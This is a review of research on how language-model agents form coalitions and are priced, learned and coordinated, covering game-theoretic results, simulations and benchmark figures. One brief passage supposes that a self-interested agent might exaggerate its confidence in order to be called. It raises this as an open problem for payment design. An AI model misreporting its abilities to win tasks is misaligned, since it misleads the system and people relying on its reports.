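In *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, Mojtaba Eslami considers which language-model agents a system should call for a task. A coalition's value is the expected quality of its work minus weighted penalties for delay, the risk of errors or unsafe actions, and duplicated work. Its net utility is that value minus a price for each agent, which covers tokens and computing, and a price for each channel between agents. If five agents can all talk to one another, five agent prices and ten channel prices are subtracted.

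The system starts with no agents and repeatedly adds the one with the largest marginal contribution, until no remaining agent would contribute enough to justify its price. This is the marginal order for an idle agent. The procedure never removes or reassigns an agent. Eslami leaves the choice of channels to future work.

In a simulation with eight agents and 500 tasks, this procedure reached 99.5 per cent of the best net utility, while calling all eight agents reached 38.8 per cent. The simulated agents were specialists with little overlap, which Eslami acknowledges favours the method. When he added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to the values the system used for its choices, the result fell to 79.2 per cent. That noise is large, since the best coalition was worth about 0.675 on average in the main simulation.

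The share of tasks where the system chose exactly the best coalition fell much faster, from 87.5 to 3.5 per cent. Many coalitions have almost the same value, so noise often changes which one looks best, but choosing the wrong one loses little value. Synergy between particular pairs of agents lowered the result more than noise did, since the system adds only one agent at a time. Even with exact values, synergy reduced the result to as little as 66 per cent.

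Eslami also explains why a classical stability result doesn't apply here. In a convex game, an agent adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one. Shapley payoffs then lie in the core, so no subgroup could earn more by leaving the full team. With diminishing returns, an agent adds less to a larger group. For example, if two agents are worth 10 each alone but only 10 in total together, they would get 5 each, so either would rather leave.

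He leaves open whether the core can contain anything when returns diminish, apart from the case where values add up. It is empty in every other case. Each agent must receive at least what it is worth alone, so the payments must total at least the sum of those values. With diminishing returns, the full team is worth less than that sum unless every agent adds the same amount whoever else is present.

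It is still unknown how this relates to Nash-stable allocations, and whether payments could keep agents honest. A self-interested agent might exaggerate its confidence in order to be called. Known payment schemes that make honest reporting an agent's best strategy assume that the system finds the exact best allocation, and nobody has shown that they still work with noisy estimates. Eslami proposes a test with real language models but hasn't run it.

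### Learning from past allocations

A planner might learn from records of earlier coalitions instead of trying out new ones. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a consulting firm that has only past project results and peer reviews. Each pair of consultants has a mutual value between −1 and 1, which may differ between projects, and a consultant's utility is the sum of their pair values. Consultants may join several projects at once.

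The method averages the recorded values for each pair and adds a margin of error that shrinks as the pair appears more often. For any allocation, it then makes an optimistic estimate of the most each agent could get by moving and a pessimistic estimate of what the agent gets now. It looks for the allocation that makes the largest difference between the two estimates, across all agents, as small as possible. With high probability, no agent could gain more than that difference by moving.

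If the records show what each agent got from each teammate, Cohen requires them to cover certain coalition sizes. For example, if a stable allocation puts three people on finance, the records must include finance teams of two, three and four, because one person could leave or join. Cohen proves that if even one required size is missing, every algorithm will, on some game, choose an allocation in which an agent could gain at least ½ by moving, however many records there are. If the records cover every required size, his theorem guarantees a limit on the possible gain that shrinks in proportion to 1/√M for M records. But the constant is so large that with ten agents, five coalitions, 99 per cent confidence and good coverage of sizes, the limit drops below 1 only after about 14 trillion records.

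Covering the sizes isn't enough, though, as a small counterexample shows. Four agents each choose coalition 1 or 2, and only agents 1 and 4 have a pair value other than 0. In one game they are worth 1 to each other in coalition 1 and −1 in coalition 2, and in another game the reverse. The records contain three allocations:

- Agents 1, 2 and 3 in coalition 1, and agent 4 in coalition 2.
- Agent 1 in coalition 1, and agents 2, 3 and 4 in coalition 2.
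- Agents 1 and 2 in coalition 1, and agents 3 and 4 in coalition 2.

Both games have a stable allocation with two agents in each coalition, so the condition requires records of coalitions with one to three agents, and the records include all these sizes. But agents 1 and 4 never appear together, so the records are the same for both games. In the first game, agent 1 always gets 1 more from coalition 1 than from coalition 2, and in the second game the reverse is true. Under any fixed allocation, agent 1 could therefore gain 1 by switching coalitions in one of the games. If the allocation is chosen at random, its expected gain from switching is still at least ½ in one of them.

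The records also need to include every relevant pair of agents together in each coalition where that matters, as random past allocations do. If ten agents each chose one of five coalitions at random in 30,000 records, each pair would share a given coalition about 1,200 times. Cohen's margin for one pair value would then be about 0.13, and for a coalition with four other members the margins would add up to about 0.5.

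Records that show only each agent's overall utility have to be more varied. If agent 1 got 0.3 with agent 2 and 0.5 with agents 2 and 3, then agent 3 is worth 0.2 to agent 1, but a planner can't work this out if agents 2 and 3 always appear together. Cohen's condition here is that the M records are as informative as a fixed fraction of M records drawn from the allocations that one agent's move could produce. The error again shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

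In simulations with 5 to 25 agents, the error bound fell as the number of random records grew, but stayed high when only one agent's choices varied. Cohen measured closeness to stability and did not report the total utility of the learned allocations.

### Language models that choose their coalitions

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu let language models judge which coalition to join. Agents have a score between 0 and 1 in each of mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A coalition's value is the average of its members' highest scores in the three skills, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × |S|^1.3, where |S| is the number of members. The members share this value equally.

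Guo and colleagues prove that a Nash-stable allocation exists, and that switching one agent at a time reaches one, under these main conditions:

- Any two different payoffs for an agent differ by at least δ.
- An agent reliably prefers the better of two coalitions when their payoffs differ by more than ε, and ε is less than δ/2.
- Every switch that raises an agent's own share also raises total utility.
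- A more capable agent is never worth less to a coalition than a less capable one.

Equal shares generally do not guarantee that the third condition holds. The paper gives a counterexample in which a weak agent keeps following a strong one, as in the earlier two-player chase.

The second condition also failed in the experiments. The smallest payoff difference was about 0.08, so ε would have to be below 0.04, but the estimates of ε were 0.14 to 0.22, depending on the model. For payoff differences smaller than these estimates, the models chose the better coalition no more often than chance.

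Guo and colleagues therefore also give a lower limit on the probability of stability, based on how consistently agents answer the same question. With an 86 per cent chance of consistency on each of five close decisions and 98 per cent on each of ten easy ones, they get

0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35

The 0.90 is the share of consistent runs in the same experiments that ended in a stable allocation, so this doesn't independently predict the result.

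The experiments used six agents, with two running each of three 2024 models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The agents formed coalitions to answer 200 questions, and each coalition answered by majority vote. One agent could move per round, for up to 30 rounds. The main prompt contained instructions to compare skills, estimate the value of each coalition, consider coordination costs and then state a preference.

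| How agents chose | Runs judged stable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random coalitions | 28.3% | 0.58 |
| Greedy choice by equal share | 52.1% | 0.69 |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.72 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.75 |
| Majority of several reasoning attempts | 62.7% | 0.77 |
| Coalition prompt | 73.2% | 0.81 |

With the coalition prompt, the share of stable runs fell from 82.3 per cent with four agents to 57.2 per cent with ten.

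Guo and colleagues judged stability by asking each agent whether it wanted to move. Under their own payoff formula, the only Nash-stable allocation has all six agents working alone, which also gives the highest total payoff, yet the agents formed 2.8 coalitions on average. Even the six agents' best scores average only 0.76, and the formula subtracts 0.37 for coordinating a pair. No agent in a group can therefore earn more than 0.20, whereas every agent earns at least 0.51 alone.

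In one run that the paper presents as a success, agent 1 stopped working alone and joined agents 2 and 3, expecting the group to cover the required skills better. By the formula, agent 1's payoff fell from 0.57 to 0.04, and the combined value of the two coalitions fell from 0.93 to 0.11. The formula's penalty for working together may be too large. Guo and colleagues didn't report how accurate the agents were when they all worked alone, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures.

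### Do language models follow a rule when told to?

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) write in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that most models can follow an explicit instruction to play the best response to a given payoff formula. In their tests of two economic games without coalitions, agents prompted to maximise only their current-round payoff settled at the Nash equilibrium. This fits a theorem in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) that agents that predict the others' next actions and respond to them eventually come close to such an equilibrium.

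When the agents played ten rounds and the prompt explained how everyone could gain by bidding less for a shared resource, they instead lowered their bids and came close to the highest total payoff. Two agents that each bid 0.5 earned 0.5 each, while two that each bid 0.1 earned 0.9 each. The prompt practically recommended this strategy, so the result is weak evidence of spontaneous cooperation. But it suggests that an engineer who relies on a particular payoff has to keep the prompt from encouraging agents to pursue something else.

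Following the rule does not help if the agent's estimates are poor. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models how likely they were to solve each of 93 software tasks. Their average stated chances ranged from 61 to 93 per cent, but they solved between 75 and 81 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview stated 92.9 per cent and GPT-5-mini 61.4 per cent. On a task worth 10, Gemini's expected value would therefore appear 3.2 higher than GPT-5-mini's, when the true difference was 0.5. The models also underestimated how many tokens they would use, and the median estimate was a fiftieth of the actual number. Showing the models their past results improved their predictions but hardly changed their profits in a simulated auction.

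Language models do better when they are given the numbers. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, simulated two to six robots that each had to reach a different goal. Each robot's language model received a table of all the distances and ranked the goals. If two robots wanted the same goal, their models separately chose which robot should get it. For example, if robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from H, and robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H, sending robot 2 to G and robot 1 to H lets both arrive within 5 steps instead of 8.

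With the two Gemma 4 models, the robots agreed at the first attempt in 96.6 and 99.0 per cent of conflicts. The last robot arrived after about 13.8 steps on average, compared with 13.2 for the best assignment and 16.1 when robots went for the nearest goal. With two older Llama models, the robots took over 17 steps. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (2025), which this study builds on, also found that explicit distances were critical for good assignments. In both studies each goal takes one robot and the aim is for the last robot to arrive as early as possible, so neither tests the marginal order directly.

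### Reorganising teams, fixed teams and coordinators

No published experiment seems to compare language models that switch coalitions by marginal contribution with both a fixed team and a central coordinator. Some studies compare other ways of organising agents with one of the two.

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, let nine agents form research teams and reorganise them when progress stalled. Agents proposed changes in a discussion, and the affected teams could veto them. With the same budget for experiments, the reorganising agents beat teams with a fixed structure on each of four tasks.

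| Task | Fixed teams | Reorganising teams |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a drug's effect on the heart (higher is better) | 0.807 | 0.867 |
| Communication between cells (higher is better) | 0.628 | 0.924 |
| Binding of drugs to blood proteins (higher is better) | 0.811 | 0.873 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9833 | 0.9777 |

Part of the gain came from choosing better teams at the start. On the last task, fixed teams that began with the same members and hypotheses as the teams that reorganised reached 0.9794, so reorganising later accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

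*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared a central coordinator with agents that took turns in a fixed order. Each agent saw the finished work of the agents before it, then chose its own role or sat out. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, taking turns scored 0.875 and the coordinator 0.767, as graded by another model. Agents running either of two other models showed similar gains. The coordinator was a language model, which is a much weaker baseline than an exact planner. Agents also chose a role only once.

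In a smaller pilot with a weaker model, agents that chose at the same time scored 0.503, while agents that took turns scored 0.724. Dochkina attributes the gap to agents taking the same roles because they couldn't see one another's choices.

Joining a stronger teammate can also be a mistake. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that self-organised teams of language models did worse than their best member, by up to 41.1 per cent on machine-learning tests, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The teams tended to average their members' views. Guo and colleagues, Eslami, and Yang and colleagues all value a coalition by the best score any member has in each skill. That formula overstates what a newcomer adds to a team that averages views, so an agent that relies on it may join a coalition and make it worse.
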